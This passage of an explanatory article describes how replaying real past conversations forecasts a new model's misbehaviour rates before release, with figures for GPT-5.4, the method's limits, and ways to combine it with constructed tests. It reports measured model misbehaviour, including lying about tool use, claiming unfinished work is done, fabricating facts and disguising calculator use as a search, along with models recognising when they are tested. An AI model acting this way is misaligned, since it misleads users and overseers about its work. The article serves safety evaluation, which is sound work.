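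Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They left out business customers, software that calls the models directly, conversations with attached files, and people who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. The 20 categories include hateful content, lying about the use of tools, and claiming to have finished work that isn't done. Here are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

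| Category | Previous model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast for this behavior was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error among the 20 forecasts. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. Any differences between those replies and the real ones could only come from the test setup, such as tools that behaved differently. The setup caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

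The forecast rate can match the rate measured after release even if both are wrong. If the judge misses half of all fabricated facts before and after release, both rates will be too low but can still match.

### What the 92% covers

In the best-known result, replay correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for OpenAI's standard test. That test uses difficult prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The percentages cover only disallowed content, such as hate or violence, and only cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. There were 13 such cases, of which replay got 12 right and the standard test 7. Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, replay got 20 right (74%) and the standard test 16 (59%). When the researchers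 added categories such as lying about tools, which the standard test doesn't cover, replay was right in 84% of cases with a large change.

Replay was right and the standard test wrong in five of the 13 cases, and the reverse never happened. Three of the five concern extremism, where the standard test found no failures with any of the models and so couldn't predict a direction. Without the extremism cases, replay was right in 9 of 10 and the standard test in 7. The researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes only for GPT-5.4, and they did so after its release. They reconstructed the predictions for the earlier models afterwards. GPT-5.4 accounts for four of the 13 cases, of which replay got all four right and the standard test two.

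Before a release, evaluators don't know which rates will change by a factor of at least 1.5, only which changes replay predicts. In the published figures for disallowed content, replay predicted a change of at least that size in 12 of the 27 cases, and the rate moved in the predicted direction in 10 of those 12, or 83%. That figure is closer to what a developer can expect when deciding whether to release a model.

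OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the models, so if the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, the median error calculated from the published rates is also about 1.5, but so is the median error from assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. Replay was closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. On the measure that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance, replay was not better overall than assuming no change (p = 0.66).

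Replay is therefore most useful for detecting change. GPT-5.2 lied about tools in 65 of 100,000 replies, and replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would do so about three times as often.

Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise when it is being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests. These were mostly exam questions, coding tasks and staged temptations to misbehave, so the figures don't show how easily an agent would recognise a simulated customer.

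### Where replay stops

Replay ends after one reply. If the old model answered a question and the new one asks for an account number instead, the customer's real next message no longer fits. Evaluators can't learn whether the customer would have given the number or whether the agent would then have refunded the right card. The earlier replies in the conversation also come from the old model, so replay can't show problems that the new model would build up over several turns. Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating more turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates. But their judge checked single replies for misbehaviour, whereas most tests of customer-service agents measure the outcome of the whole task.

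Agents that use tools are also risky to test, because an unreleased model that can really issue refunds could do damage during the test. In an experiment with about 120,000 coding conversations from OpenAI's own staff, the researchers had another language model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model trying to pick the real conversation from a pair mistakenly chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could also consult the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

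Replay also cannot reliably detect failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, by OpenAI's estimate. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of one million. The researchers assume that the automatic search for new kinds of misbehaviour will reliably notice a new kind only if the sample contains at least ten examples. With 700,000 conversations, that sets the threshold at about 1 in 35,000.

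Old conversations don't include future customers, and a new feature can attract people with different requests. Even with the same model, rates often varied more from week to week than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during this time. A company without its own records can use public ones, with some loss of accuracy. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations.

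### Adding frequencies to constructed tests

Constructed scenarios can include long conversations, rare dangers and future customers, but their failure rates depend on how hard the evaluators made them. OpenAI warns that error rates on its difficult prompts don't represent average use. Nor can they be converted to real rates with a fixed factor, because the ratio varies by category. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content on 6.7% of the difficult prompts for that category, about 60 times its rate in real use. It produced disallowed violent content on 16.9% of the prompts for that category, more than 1,200 times the real rate. It had no failures on the prompts for non-violent wrongdoing, but about 11 in 100,000 of its real replies had failures of that kind.

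The simplest way to combine the two approaches is to take *f* from the failure map and *w* from real records. Evaluators sort a random sample of real conversations into the map's cells and count them. Small cells need a large sample. If 10 of 2,000 conversations belong to a cell, its estimated share is 0.5%, with a 95% interval of 0.3% to 0.9%. Wrongly sorting 1% of the other conversations into that cell would triple its apparent share.

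For rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, just as one reweights the results of adaptive searches. Suppose a bank worries about customers whom a fraudster is pressuring to transfer money, and they appear in 1 of 50,000 conversations. Ten million stored conversations would contain about 200 of them. If the new agent gives a harmful reply in 10 of those 200, it fails 5% of the time with these customers, or about once in a million conversations overall. Finding ten such failures by random replay would take about ten million new replies instead of 200. The estimate covers only this danger, and it is too low if the search of the records misses some of these customers.

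Evaluators can also make the harmful replies themselves more common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that samples replies from an altered, less safe version of the model and weights each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If a harmful reply is 10,000 times as likely under the altered model, each occurrence counts as 1/10,000. Ten occurrences in 1,000 samples would then give a probability of one in a million. This probability is for a single request, so evaluators still need real records to know how often people make that request.

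Evaluators could test more than a single reply by starting from real conversations, letting the new agent answer, and having a simulated customer continue. The openings would be realistic and appear as often as they do in real use, but the continuations would have the usual weaknesses of simulated users, such as the lack of resistance that Chen found.

When a situation has no history, evaluators have to assume a range for its share of real conversations. If an agent fails 20% of simulated conversations about a new kind of loan, and the loan will come up in between 0.1% and 5% of real conversations, it will add between 0.02 and 1 failure per 100 conversations. Most of that range comes from not knowing how many customers will ask about the loan, so a week of real conversations after a limited release would narrow it, while more simulations would hardly help.
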